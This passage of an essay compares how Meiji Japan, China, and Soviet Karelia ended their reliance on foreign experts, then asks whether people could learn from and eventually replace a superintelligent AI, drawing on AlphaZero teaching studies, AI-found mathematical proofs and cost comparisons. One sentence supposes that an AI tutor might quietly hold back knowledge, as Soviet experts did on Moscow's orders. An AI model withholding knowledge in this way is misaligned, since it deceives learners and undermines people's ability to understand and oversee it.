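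The scientists also knew that the goal was possible, because four other countries had already reached it. If an experiment failed, they could conclude that they had made a mistake rather than that the goal was impossible. Leaders could commit to a date and a budget with more confidence than in truly new research. A successful test was also easy to recognise, whereas a steel plant could meet its quota for years while producing poor metal.

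### Was Soviet help decisive?

Official Chinese histories emphasise China's own efforts and describe Soviet aid as incomplete. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* goes further, arguing that foreign help hindered China in the longer term. It rejects the claim by Soviet leaders and scientists that they had saved China at least 15 years. Shen and Xia, however, conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the six nuclear agreements it signed with Moscow. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chinese Nuclear Program* (2018) describes the project as mostly independent but greatly helped by Soviet support and Western sources.

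The claim that Soviet help saved China 15 years is hard to believe. China took less than ten years from the party's decision in January 1955 to the test. If the claim were right, China would have needed almost 25 years without Soviet help and would have succeeded around 1979. That seems far too long for a country with physicists as good as Wang Ganchang and Qian and a government so determined to have the bomb.

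Soviet help seems to have done China more good than harm overall. China lost time waiting for a model bomb that never came, and had to redo some designs. But it received a working reactor, a nearly finished plant and years of instruction. About 260 Chinese gained training and experience in nuclear engineering and design alone. China could not have got any of this from another country in the 1950s.

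Shen and Xia are probably right that China could not have built a bomb by 1964 without Soviet help, but it might well have built one later. In 1959 its leaders expected to need eight years, and they took a little over five. Either the Soviet foundation was better than they thought or they had planned cautiously.

Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the decision to withhold the model a blunder, because it came too late to stop China and ended Moscow's influence over the programme. Khrushchev seems to have understood that it was too late. On 3 October 1964, 13 days before the test, he told Japanese politicians that China could set off a bomb because the Soviet Union had taught it how.

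### The cost of coming first

The party gave the programme these privileges, each of which deprived someone else, during and just after the famine. The decision of July 1961 gave the nuclear ministry the use of a Beijing hospital, a large sanatorium and a direct supply of medicines. The ministry also took a skilled mining team from the coal ministry and a school from each of two other ministries. All its freight travelled as military cargo.

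Even the nuclear institute lost nearly 2,000 employees during the famine years, though most of them went to new sites run by the same ministry. Its research on nuclear power stations and on nuclear uses in medicine and farming stopped or shrank once the bomb became the priority.

The programme replaced the Soviet experts but did not catch up with the Soviet Union. China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026) describes it as short of resources and so far behind the superpowers that catching up looked impossible. Mao saw little point in "a beggar competing with a king over treasures" and accepted a small arsenal. The Soviet experts were easier to replace because China did not try to equal the Soviet Union.

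China could not have used the same method across its whole economy. The programme could take a mining team from one ministry and a school from another only because those ministries had a lower priority. By Spengler's figures, the academy had fewer than a thousand fully trained scientists in 1960, so it could not have spared a team like Qian's for every industry that had lost its Soviet experts. Seven deputy premiers could not have supervised each of the 91 steel plants that had received machines but no training. The nuclear programme may have taken engineers that some of those plants needed, although nobody appears to have measured this.

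## What the Japanese and Chinese cases have in common and where they differ

Nine conditions seem to explain most of what happened in Japan and China. The table has separate columns for China's steel plants and its nuclear programme because they lost their Soviet experts in the same summer, with very different results. The nuclear programme had about a year's warning and priority in recruiting the country's scientists, and the steel plants had neither. Japan could take two decades or more to replace its foreign experts.

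| Condition | Meiji Japan | China's steel plants | China's nuclear programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer set the date | Yes, through fixed contracts | No, Moscow did | No, Moscow did |
| Time to prepare | About 20 years, and 40 for locomotives | A few weeks | About a year |
| Trained successors in post | Yes, for most jobs | At 98 of 304 plants | Yes, though many were beginners |
| Knowledge in a readable form | Yes, from the 1880s | Partly | Partly, as many designs were unfinished |
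| More than one country to learn from | Yes | Hardly, before the 1970s | Yes, through physicists trained in the West |
| A gap that training could close | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a small arsenal |
| A motive to replace the experts | Strong | Weak until 1960 | Strong from 1959 |
| Experts who wanted or had to go home | Most had to | All had to | All had to |
| Rulers able to judge results | Usually | Poorly | Yes |

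### How much each condition mattered

Japanese ministries decided when a foreign expert left, usually by letting his contract lapse. In China, the Soviet government decided when its experts left, and 91 steel plants had machines that their staff had not been taught to use. But the Soviet government also chose when to withdraw its experts from the nuclear programme, and China tested a bomb four years later. Controlling the date therefore seems to have mattered mainly because it gave the employer time to prepare, and an early warning could do much the same.

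Japan's control was also less secure than it looks. In 1876 nearly all the foreigners on its railways were British, and Japan had no train drivers of its own and nobody who had directed the building of a line. If the British had all left that year, Japan would have had no experienced people of its own to replace them in those jobs. Fortunately for Japan, they were on individual contracts, and Britain wanted to keep selling it rails and engines. China, by contrast, depended on a single government that had quarrelled with it.

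Time helped only if somebody used it to train successors and then gave them the work. Some of Japan's new engineers could not find jobs in the early 1880s, so they did not replace any foreign experts. The steel plants provide the best evidence for any of the nine conditions, because only the plants with trained staff kept improving.

Written knowledge helped Japan a good deal, but in China it was not enough. The plants that received only machines fell behind even though Russian textbooks were plentiful. But workers could not have learned to run a particular furnace from a general textbook, and the departing experts may have taken the documents that explained how.

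Japan could compare British, American and German locomotives, so it did not have to accept one country's advice. China had no other group of foreign experts to turn to in 1960, although it had already learned from the West indirectly. Giorcelli and Li note that Soviet planners had adopted "scientific management" from the United States in the early 1930s, and that Soviet experts later taught it to Chinese factory supervisors. The nuclear programme was better placed because some of its leading physicists had trained in Berlin and Paris.

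In every case, training could close the gap between local people and foreign experts. Japan took four decades to master locomotive design, but an able Japanese engineer could have learned everything the foreign engineers knew. Because this was true of all the cases, comparing them cannot show what would happen if training could not close the gap.

The two countries' motives differed more. Japan wanted to save money on foreign salaries and to win equality with the West. Chinese leaders valued self-reliance but twice asked the Soviet experts to stay. In both cases, the experts' wishes mattered less than their position. Many British engineers would have liked a permanent post in Japan but had no claim to one, and the Soviet experts could not refuse an order from Moscow.

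Japanese officials could see whether a train arrived, and Chinese leaders could see whether a bomb exploded, but poor steel was harder to notice. Officials also had trouble judging decisions whose results took decades to appear, such as Japan's choice of a narrow railway gauge.

### Learning while the teacher was still there

The main difference is that Japan, unlike China, could keep a foreign expert until his pupil had learned the job. British train drivers, for example, stayed until their Japanese firemen could take over. If a ministry had been too optimistic about how quickly a pupil would learn, it could extend the expert's contract.

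This overlap helped to test skills as well as teach them. People often do not know which skills they lack until they try to work alone, particularly when the skills are tacit. Japan usually discovered such gaps while it still employed someone who could fill them, whereas China found many of its gaps, such as those at Tangshan, only after July 1960, when no experts were left to ask.

One drawback of overlapping with foreign experts is that people can put off learning a job that someone else is doing well. Japanese railway staff took about twenty years to learn to draw up timetables, and Nie Rongzhen complained that Soviet help had made China too ready to ask for more. One could argue that a sudden break is therefore good for the learner.

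The steel plants are strong evidence against that argument, since those without training had every reason to learn after 1960 and still fell behind. The need to learn helped people who already had a foundation, such as the nuclear physicists, but did not give one to people who lacked it.

### The problem of reasoning from successes

Japan and China are famous examples because they succeeded. Historians pay less attention to countries that hired foreign experts and never replaced them, or that let their factories decay after the experts left. If those countries also had fixed contracts, engineering schools and translated books, these things do not explain why Japan and China succeeded.

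The steel study partly avoids the problem, since it follows both the plants that did well and those that did badly. But all the plants were in one country and lost their experts on the same day. Two other cases widen the comparison. One is a Chinese institution that foreigners ran for almost a century, and the other is a Soviet region that hired foreigners for only a few years.

### The Chinese Maritime Customs Service

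In 1854 rebels in Shanghai drove out the Chinese customs collectors, and foreign inspectors took over as a temporary measure. The Chinese government kept the arrangement and extended it to other ports for two reasons, according to Horowitz's *The Chinese Maritime Customs Service, 1854–1949*. The inspectors worked out what each merchant owed, but Chinese banks took the money, which left less room for corruption. Beijing also received accurate reports, which gave it more control over customs than over other taxes.

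The first head of the service was Horatio Nelson Lay, who later mishandled Japan's railway loan. In 1862 he bought China a fleet of gunboats, but the fleet's British commander had agreed to take orders only from Lay. The Chinese government dismissed Lay. China was then as able as Japan to get rid of a foreigner who overstepped his authority.

Robert Hart, Lay's deputy, replaced him in 1863 and ran the service until he went on leave in 1908. Hart, who was from Northern Ireland, told his staff that they worked for "a Chinese, and not a foreign Service", and Chinese officials came to rely on his advice. But he controlled every promotion, and in more than 40 years he made no serious effort to bring Chinese employees into management. At first he could plausibly say that too few of them had the necessary education or language skills. Horowitz writes that this was untrue by the 1910s, when Hart's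 successor, Francis Aglen, still chose not to give Chinese staff positions of authority.

The service required its foreign office staff to study Chinese and pass examinations in it, which removed the language barrier, one of the usual reasons for training local successors. Brunero adds in *Britain's Imperial Cornerstone in China* that Chinese office staff moved between ports much less often than foreigners. This gave them fewer chances to learn all the work that a senior post required.

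China also lost much of its freedom to change the arrangement. After its defeat by Japan in 1895 and the Boxer uprising of 1900, it borrowed heavily to pay indemnities and pledged the customs revenue as security. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told Parliament that for two of these loans, in 1896 and 1898, China had promised to leave the administration of the customs as it was for as long as the loans ran (Hansard, 1906). Japan would have limited its own freedom in a similar way if it had signed the treaty on foreign judges in 1887.

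After the revolution of 1911, the service collected the money itself and paid foreign creditors before passing on the rest. But the debts do not fully explain why foreigners stayed in charge. In 1927 the government in Beijing dismissed Aglen, who had resisted its demands for money, despite British protests. Two years later the new Nationalist government was free to choose his successor and chose another Briton, Hart's nephew Frederick Maze.

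The Nationalists had good reasons to be cautious. Customs supplied between 41 and 54 per cent of the government's receipts each year from 1929 to 1934, according to official figures that Brunero reproduces. Foreign lenders also trusted a customs service headed by a foreigner. Chang and Kao (2024), in *Cosmopolitan collaboration and wartime collaborationism*, argue that even rival Chinese and Japanese-backed governments tolerated the service until 1941 because they all benefited from its work.

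Under Maze, Chinese staff began to move into senior posts. Ding Guitang became deputy head during the Second World War and was the first Chinese person in the service's leadership. The last foreign head, an American, moved to Taiwan in 1949 and resigned the next year.

Chang, in *Government, Imperialism and Nationalism in China*, sees this history as a success. He argues that the government deliberately encouraged junior Chinese staff to learn from their foreign superiors so that they could eventually take over, and they did. Ding's career fits that view, and shows that people can learn a job without official recognition. But if the government had such a plan, it was very slow. Qualified Chinese candidates existed by the 1910s, and a foreigner remained at the top for another three decades.

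Trained successors were therefore not enough to end the reliance on foreigners. The successors could easily do the work, and the rulers could easily judge it by counting the revenue, but good results gave the rulers a reason to keep the foreigners. Employing people of more than 20 nationalities did not make the foreigners easier to replace either. For most of the service's history, no government both wanted to replace its foreign managers and was free to do so.

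### North American workers in Soviet Karelia

The Soviet Union had itself relied on foreign experts about twenty years before it sent its own to China. *The Effect of Western Technology on Soviet Industrial Development* (Markevich and Santavirta, 2025) studies the largest single Soviet recruitment from abroad. Between 1931 and 1933, about 5,000 workers of Finnish descent came from the United States and Canada to Soviet Karelia, a forested region on the Finnish border. Most of those with a trade were loggers, drivers, mechanics or builders. Many had lost their jobs in the Great Depression, and they signed two-year contracts.

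Moscow wanted the newcomers to teach as well as work. One forestry course had about 200 hours of theory and 600 of practice, and some 500 students had qualified as junior forestry managers by the end of 1935. The newcomers also brought tractors, saws and axes. In 1934 a local factory began copying the Canadian axe, which later became known as the "Onegan" axe, after the factory.

Markevich and Santavirta studied records of 384 wood-processing enterprises in Karelia and the neighbouring Northern Region from 1925 to 1938. They compared enterprises near the North Americans' settlements with the others, before and after the North Americans arrived. Output per worker rose by about 62 per cent more at the enterprises near the settlements. The North Americans made up at most 8 per cent of the industry's workforce, so their own labour cannot account for the difference.

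Officials may have sent the foreigners to places that were about to do well anyway. To check this, the researchers made another estimate using distance from the border and the areas the secret police wanted foreigners kept away from for security reasons. This estimate was even larger, at about 98 per cent. It is less precise, but it gives no sign that favourable placement inflated the main result.

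The gains depended heavily on who was learning. Productivity rose by 39 per cent in districts with average literacy, and by about 94 per cent where literacy was 11 percentage points higher. A shared language seems to have mattered too, because the newcomers spoke Finnish but little or no Russian. In districts with average literacy and no speakers of Finnish or related languages, the estimated gain was close to zero. This result is less certain, since it appears only when the calculation also accounts for literacy.

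Productivity was still higher in 1938, after many of the North American teachers had returned home and Stalin's purges had removed others. But officials had recorded only about 2,300 departures by the end of 1935. Although some people left unrecorded, many of the North Americans may still have been in Karelia then. The productivity records therefore cover only a few years after most of them had gone, compared with 40 years in the steel study. The records also don't show how much of the gain came from the teaching and how much from the tractors and tools.

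Karelia is further evidence that schooling and a common language help, but it makes long preparation look less necessary. A few years were apparently enough, probably because a logger can learn to use a better saw much faster than an engineer can learn to design a locomotive. The region also didn't need several groups of foreigners to learn from.

High cost was not a necessary motive either. An experienced North American earned about 200 roubles a month, compared with 120 for a local worker, a far smaller gap than in Meiji Japan. Markevich and Santavirta calculate that the scheme would have paid for itself even if the foreigners had earned 3.8 times their actual wages. The Soviet government trained local people anyway because it wanted North American methods used in forests all over the country.

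### Which conditions look necessary

Of the conditions for ending reliance on experts, trained successors seem the most likely to be necessary. Wherever people later improved what the experts had left, someone had taught them first. Training successors also requires that the gap between the experts and the learners be one that training can close. The cases do not test this second condition, but it is hard to see how anyone could do without it.

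Learners also have to understand their teachers, whether through translated books, interpreters or a shared language. Books in the learner's own language greatly helped spread knowledge, but the first Japanese engineers managed by learning English.

Ending the reliance also seems to require either that the employer wants to replace the experts, as in Japan, or that the experts have to leave whether the employer likes it or not, as in China. For decades neither happened at the Customs Service, and competent Chinese staff went on working under foreigners.

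The remaining conditions look helpful rather than essential. The nuclear programme succeeded even though China did not choose when the Soviet experts left, and the steel plants with trained staff managed with little warning and little contact with other countries. The rulers' judgement mattered less than one might expect. Somebody had to be able to judge the results, but engineers inside a trained plant could recognise bad steel when officials in Beijing could not.

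These comparisons rest on very few cases. If each of the nine conditions is either present or absent, there are 512 possible combinations, and the Japanese, Chinese and Soviet examples cover about six. The examples are also not fully independent, since China borrowed technical vocabulary from Japan, and Soviet experts taught China methods that had come from America. The list may also be missing an important condition. Meiji Japan and Communist China both had governments that could tax the country and move people where they wanted them, whereas China had no effective central government for much of the Customs Service's history.

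Other countries that relied on Soviet experts would be a better test. Giorcelli and Li mention that the Soviet Union supported large state-owned factories in countries including India, Egypt, Ghana and Turkey. It offered India equipment, guidance and training for 102 projects, of which 80 went ahead. A study that followed those plants after the experts left could show whether the conditions that fit Japan and China also separate success from failure elsewhere.

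## Whether people could learn enough from superintelligent AI to replace it

Training could close the gap between Henry Dyer's students and their British teachers because they all thought in much the same way. Engineers had also already worked out most of what the students had to learn, and a bad design usually produced visible faults sooner or later, such as a cracked foundation.

All of this is less certain with superintelligent AI. No AI yet far exceeds the best people at nearly everything, but chess and mathematics offer some early evidence. Chess programs have been stronger than any human for decades, and in 2026 AI began to solve famous mathematical problems that people had been unable to solve.

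### What chess grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong matches between human chess concepts and the patterns inside the program, although a program trained this way might have played in a way that made no sense to people.

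In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not. They then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held a world championship title.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations, and its neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers compared continuations that AlphaZero preferred with ones that it rated lower. For each concept, they looked for the simplest list of weights v, apart from all zeros, such that

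v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every move t

Here z⁺(t) is the network's list of numbers after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻(t) is the list for the worse one. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. If the preferred continuation gave (5, 2) and the worse one (3, 2), a weight of 1 on the first number and 0 on the second would score them 5 and 3.

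The researchers then kept only the concepts that a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and apply to new positions, which removed 97.6 per cent of them. They dropped 27.1 per cent of the rest because patterns from human games could describe them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games. Together, these steps would leave about 17 of every 1,000 concepts. The figures do not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond people, because many of the rejected concepts were probably familiar ideas or fitted only one position. But the grandmasters were shown only concepts that the weaker version had already been able to learn.

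The grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
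| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25 per cent) | 24 of 51 (47 per cent) |

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did the same on three and did worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but their counts imply at least 0.3, because the results varied so much between concepts. The true average could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 1.5 puzzles.

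In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Because the pawn had advanced, White could later give up the queen and still come out ahead. Otherwise, White would have been losing. The researchers concede that it is unclear exactly what this puzzle has in common with another based on the same concept. The grandmasters therefore learned by watching an expert rather than reading a rule, much as Japanese firemen had learned from British train drivers.

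The study was very small, and it had no comparison group of players who studied other AlphaZero positions. The grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves, although players of their level already look for them.

They were still far from being able to replace AlphaZero, since they missed its choice in more than half of the new puzzles. Players have trained with superhuman chess programs for decades, and nobody can beat the best ones. Schut and colleagues distinguish an advantage in knowledge or reasoning from one in pure computing power, and they study only the first. People who learn a new idea about bishops from a program still cannot learn to examine thousands of positions a second.

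### Proofs that people can trust before they understand them

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, and published it as 17 million lines of code instead of an ordinary paper (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The code is in Lean, a language so precise that a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had confirmed the proof.

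Nobody has read all the code. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Japanese officials who could not have built a railway could still check whether the trains ran. Mathematicians can similarly use Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to verify a proof they could not have written. Lean's test is in one way better, because it finds errors when it checks the proof, while a badly designed bridge can stand for years before it fails. People might therefore be able to judge the work of an AI far beyond their own ability, as long as they can state exactly what they want from it.

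In most areas of life, a program cannot check whether advice is right. No program could have confirmed that 1,067 millimetres was the right gauge for Japan's railways, or that Alexander Shand's advice on banknotes was sound. The Japanese government could at least have asked another engineer or banker of similar ability, but only another superintelligent AI could give an equally good second opinion on a superintelligent AI's advice.

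A learner also needs more than a way to test results. The staff at the Tangshan steelworks could see that much of their steel was bad, but they did not know how to correct it. Similarly, a mathematician who has only the Lean code can rely on the theorem but cannot use the ideas behind it to solve another problem.

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners, including Tao, of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem usually brought new methods, which other mathematicians discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that a rush of AI solutions could break this "human transmission chain". The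 steel plants that kept improving after 1960 had a similar chain, in which trained staff taught the next generation.

The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but some mathematicians disagreed with it. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that what counts as understanding has changed before. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, and no individual can fully absorb it. Nguyen expects that a "village of mathematicians" could likewise interpret AI proofs together. This shared understanding would be enough to replace an AI, since no single engineer in Meiji Japan could have built and run a railway either.

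De Toffoli and Duede argue the opposite in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, saying that a proof should by definition give people insight. The theorem is true whether or not people call the code a proof, but they would need the insight to take over from the AI.

### How mathematicians digest AI proofs

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that this number could grow only very slightly faster than n. The model showed that some arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero, so the number can grow faster than Erdős thought possible.

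According to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), the model's proof was completely valid, but human mathematicians improved it significantly. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) adds that they distilled and simplified the argument. One mathematician who commented on the result said he did not know enough algebraic number theory to assess it in detail, which supports Nguyen's view that interpreting such proofs takes a group.

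A second AI proof, about how a moving fluid can amplify a magnetic field, was so confusing that its human editor gave up on verifying it and rewrote it from scratch. According to *An AI-discovered smooth random fast dynamo on T³* (2026), he had to rederive the outline to discuss it with a colleague, and became convinced that a quite simple argument existed. An AI model explained parts of the original to him. He called current models "lazy" because they do not try to simplify a possible strategy once they have one.

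*Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) describes an attempt to have AI turn Lean proofs into readable prose. The drafts were still hard to read after many revisions, so the researchers wrote up the ideas largely by hand and used AI to navigate the code.

In these cases, people eventually found an argument they could understand and explain. But mathematicians are more likely to publish an account of a proof they have understood than of one they haven't, so these examples may overstate how often people succeed.

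Longer proofs may be harder to understand. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI and human proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* by which earlier results each proof cites. AI proofs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled the human ones, and AI and human proofs were more likely to differ on propositions with more complex proofs. This suggests that the most advanced AI proofs could also be the least familiar, though an unfamiliar proof is not necessarily harder to follow.

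In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. The first paper about the solution appeared on 17 September. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) notes that the first paper's authors used AI to decipher the proof and did not claim to have verified it themselves. The mathematician Scott Armstrong expected people to need some weeks to understand the proof. He thought AI had changed only the order, with understanding coming after the proof instead of before it.

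The proof of the Riemann hypothesis will probably take much longer. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge put the written version at about 60,000 pages. Someone who read 20 pages a day would need more than eight years to finish it, though Alpöge guesses that most of it is unnecessary.

Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as anyone can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. He compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching further ahead than a person could. Zador is not a mathematician and relied on automatic analysis, so the comparison is tentative. If he is right, people could follow every step of the proof, and the difficulty is the number of steps. A group could divide up the reading, but it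 might never find a short explanation, because one might not exist.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) divides the work on a problem into stages. Someone finds a proof, checks it and writes it up clearly, then other mathematicians absorb it and finally rework it for textbooks. AI has greatly sped up finding and checking proofs, but Tao considers the textbook stage the most valuable.

Tao complains that AI write-ups often explain trivial steps at length and the new idea only briefly. He adds that a proof can also be too polished to teach well. Human authors tend to leave signs of what they found difficult, such as an apology or an unusually careful explanation, and readers learn from these where to slow down. Tao considers this one of the main ways mathematicians pass on tacit knowledge.

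### Learning while the AI keeps advancing

Nineteenth-century Japan was learning technology that other countries had used for decades. Mathematicians in 2026 had about two months between the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and in October OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of other problems. If there were 300 solutions, and each took five specialists six weeks to digest, they would take 9,000 person-weeks, or about a year for 200 people. Mathematicians could do that once, but not every month. Tao expects AI proofs to accumulate faster than people can check, explain or absorb them.

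However, theorems do not go out of date. Mathematicians could ignore new proofs for ten years while they studied the old ones, and would lose nothing they already had. Similarly, if people wanted only to run, repair and adapt a power station that an AI had designed, they would have a fixed amount to learn, however far the AI had advanced in the meantime.

People would fall behind in understanding a superintelligent AI's designs if they kept replacing the ones they had learned about. If a hospital adopted new AI-designed treatments every year, its doctors would have only a year to understand each one. People could make learning easier by keeping the same designs long enough to master them, but they would have to do without improvements.

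### An AI that trains its own replacements

An AI could also be a much better teacher than any foreign employee. Dyer's college trained a few hundred engineers, but one AI system could tutor millions of people at once, each in their own language. It could write both general textbooks and manuals for particular furnaces, and answer the same question as often as a student needed. With an AI teacher, the staff at Tangshan would not have had to wait for the team at Baotou to finish.

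Mathematicians already use AI in some of these ways. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) suggests that a text could let readers ask an AI for the missing steps of a proof instead of leaving it "to the reader". *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026) describes how AI helped researchers find a much shorter version of a long proof that one of them had worked out. They then checked the new version and wrote it up themselves.

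*Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) argues that when an AI result is hard to understand, its human authors have a duty to come up with an intuitive explanation. A better AI might come up with one for them. Tao expects AI to get considerably better at explaining proofs, so we can't infer much from its poor writing in 2026 about how well a superintelligent AI could teach.

Even a perfect tutor would be limited by the pupil's time and effort. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, remembers trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but while looking at the differences between successive cubes he discovered a pattern:

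| | |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences of those | 12, 18, 24 |
| Differences again | 6, 6 |

The last row is always 6, or 3 × 2 × 1. For fourth powers, one more round of differences gives 24, or 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and so on. An AI could have told him this in seconds, but he would have missed the practice of working it out himself. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* quotes the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who calls AI "the best tool both for learning and not learning". Tao wants tight restrictions on the use of AI in training young mathematicians.

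Learners would also need to practice on real projects, as Dyer's students did. An AI could supervise such work very well, but people would have to reserve some jobs for learners even though the AI could do them better. Soviet experts held some things back on Moscow's orders, and people would find it hard to tell whether an AI was doing the same.

### Managing with simpler tools

People who had learned a great deal from a superintelligent AI would probably still not be its equals, so they could not take over all its research and design at the same standard. But they might manage without it by using simpler tools, just as China settled for a small nuclear arsenal instead of trying to match the Soviet one.

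The Chinese steel plants provide some support for this idea, because in the long run workers did about as well with old Chinese equipment they understood as with advanced Soviet equipment they didn't understand.

But the workers with the old equipment had never stopped using it. If an AI ran a country's electricity grid for 30 years, most of the engineers who used to run the grid would have retired, and the manual controls might be gone. People who wanted simpler tools to fall back on would have to keep using them, or at least practise with them regularly.

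Some of the AI's work might have no simpler substitute. A factory could achieve operating independence by continuing to make an antibiotic from an AI's recipe. But if bacteria became resistant to the drug and human chemists could not design another, patients would be worse off every year. People could keep many services going at a lower standard but still be unable to solve some new problems without the AI.

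Whether people could do better than this depends largely on why the AI is ahead. If its lead comes mainly from ideas that people can simplify and teach, as they did with the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, they could acquire much of its knowledge. They would still need designs that stayed the same long enough to learn from, and some way to test their own work. If the AI is ahead mainly because it can search further and consider more at once, even excellent teaching would leave most of the gap.

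The Riemann proof could provide some evidence on this. If mathematicians reduce its 60,000 pages to a few hundred that a graduate student can learn, that will support the hopeful view. If many of them try for ten years with AI's help and the shortest version still has tens of thousands of pages, the sceptics will have a much stronger case.

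## Whether people would choose to stop relying on superintelligent AI, and could

People who had learned to manage without a superintelligent AI, or with simpler tools, might keep relying on it anyway, as China kept the foreign managers of its customs service long after it could have replaced them. To stop, they would need a reason to give up the AI and enough power to do so.

### What human replacements would cost

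Meiji ministries had an obvious financial reason to replace their foreign engineers. British engineers earned 296 yen a month on average, while a Japanese railway engineer in government service might earn 35. At those rates, a ministry saved 261 yen a month, or 88 per cent, by replacing a British engineer with a Japanese graduate.

AI costs far less than the human experts who would replace it. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. The agents could search the literature and write their own programs, but got no hints. A world expert working without AI would need about a day or less to solve a typical problem. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 98 per cent of the answers right at an average cost of under three dollars per problem. If a physicist costs an employer 100,000 dollars a year and works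 250 days, a day's work costs 400 dollars.

| | Expert | Replacement | Replacement's cost relative to the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer in Meiji Japan, per month | 296 yen | 35 yen | About an eighth |
| Physics calculation in 2026 | Under 3 dollars | About 400 dollars | More than 130 times |

The physicist's salary is an assumption, but a different salary would hardly change the comparison. A physicist who spent eight hours on a problem would have to work for less than 38 cents an hour to match the AI's price.

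The comparison covers only part of a physicist's job. Chandra and colleagues chose problems with easily checked answers that experts could solve by adapting known techniques. People still had to decide what to ask and turn the question into a calculation. AI agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own. A superintelligent AI could do the rest of the job, though nobody knows what it would cost to run.

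The AI's owner might also raise the price once customers had dismissed their own experts. But even at a hundred times the price, 300 dollars a problem, the AI would still cost less than the physicist, so saving money would rarely be a reason to go back to people.

Some of Japan's motives besides saving money could also apply to AI. The petitioners who opposed foreign judges in 1887 mainly cared about who would have authority over Japanese people. Some people might likewise pay a great deal to have humans keep making decisions. But Japan could both gain independence and save money by replacing foreign experts, whereas people giving up AI would have to want independence enough to pay for it every year.

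### Falling behind those who keep it

Japan lost little by letting its British engineers go, because it usually waited until Japanese engineers could do the work about as well. A country that gave up a superintelligent AI would have to rely on people who were much less capable than the AI. Suppose its economy would grow by 5 per cent a year with the AI and 2 per cent without it. After 20 years, a rival that started at the same size and kept the AI would have an economy almost 80 per cent larger, and could probably afford a much stronger army. These growth rates are invented, but even a small difference compounds over time.

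Firms would have the same problem, even if they only wanted to keep some human skill in reserve. A laboratory with 20 physics calculations to do would pay at most 60 dollars if AI did them all. If it gave one of the 20 to a physicist for practice, the bill would rise to about 457 dollars. That is far less than the 8,000 dollars it would pay people to do all 20, but more than seven times what a competitor using only AI would pay.

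A law could remove the disadvantage by making every laboratory in the country keep its physicists in practice. Nobody could impose such a law on rival states, so they would need a treaty and a way to check that everyone was obeying it. Each government might prefer a world in which nobody relied on superintelligent AI and still refuse to go first. Meiji Japan did not have this difficulty, since it could dismiss its British engineers whether or not other countries kept theirs.

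Competition could also keep people using an AI whose results they disliked. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in practice, considers teams of people and AI whose work reflects different values than work done by people alone. Such teams could still replace purely human work if they are more efficient.

### Would governments still need their citizens?

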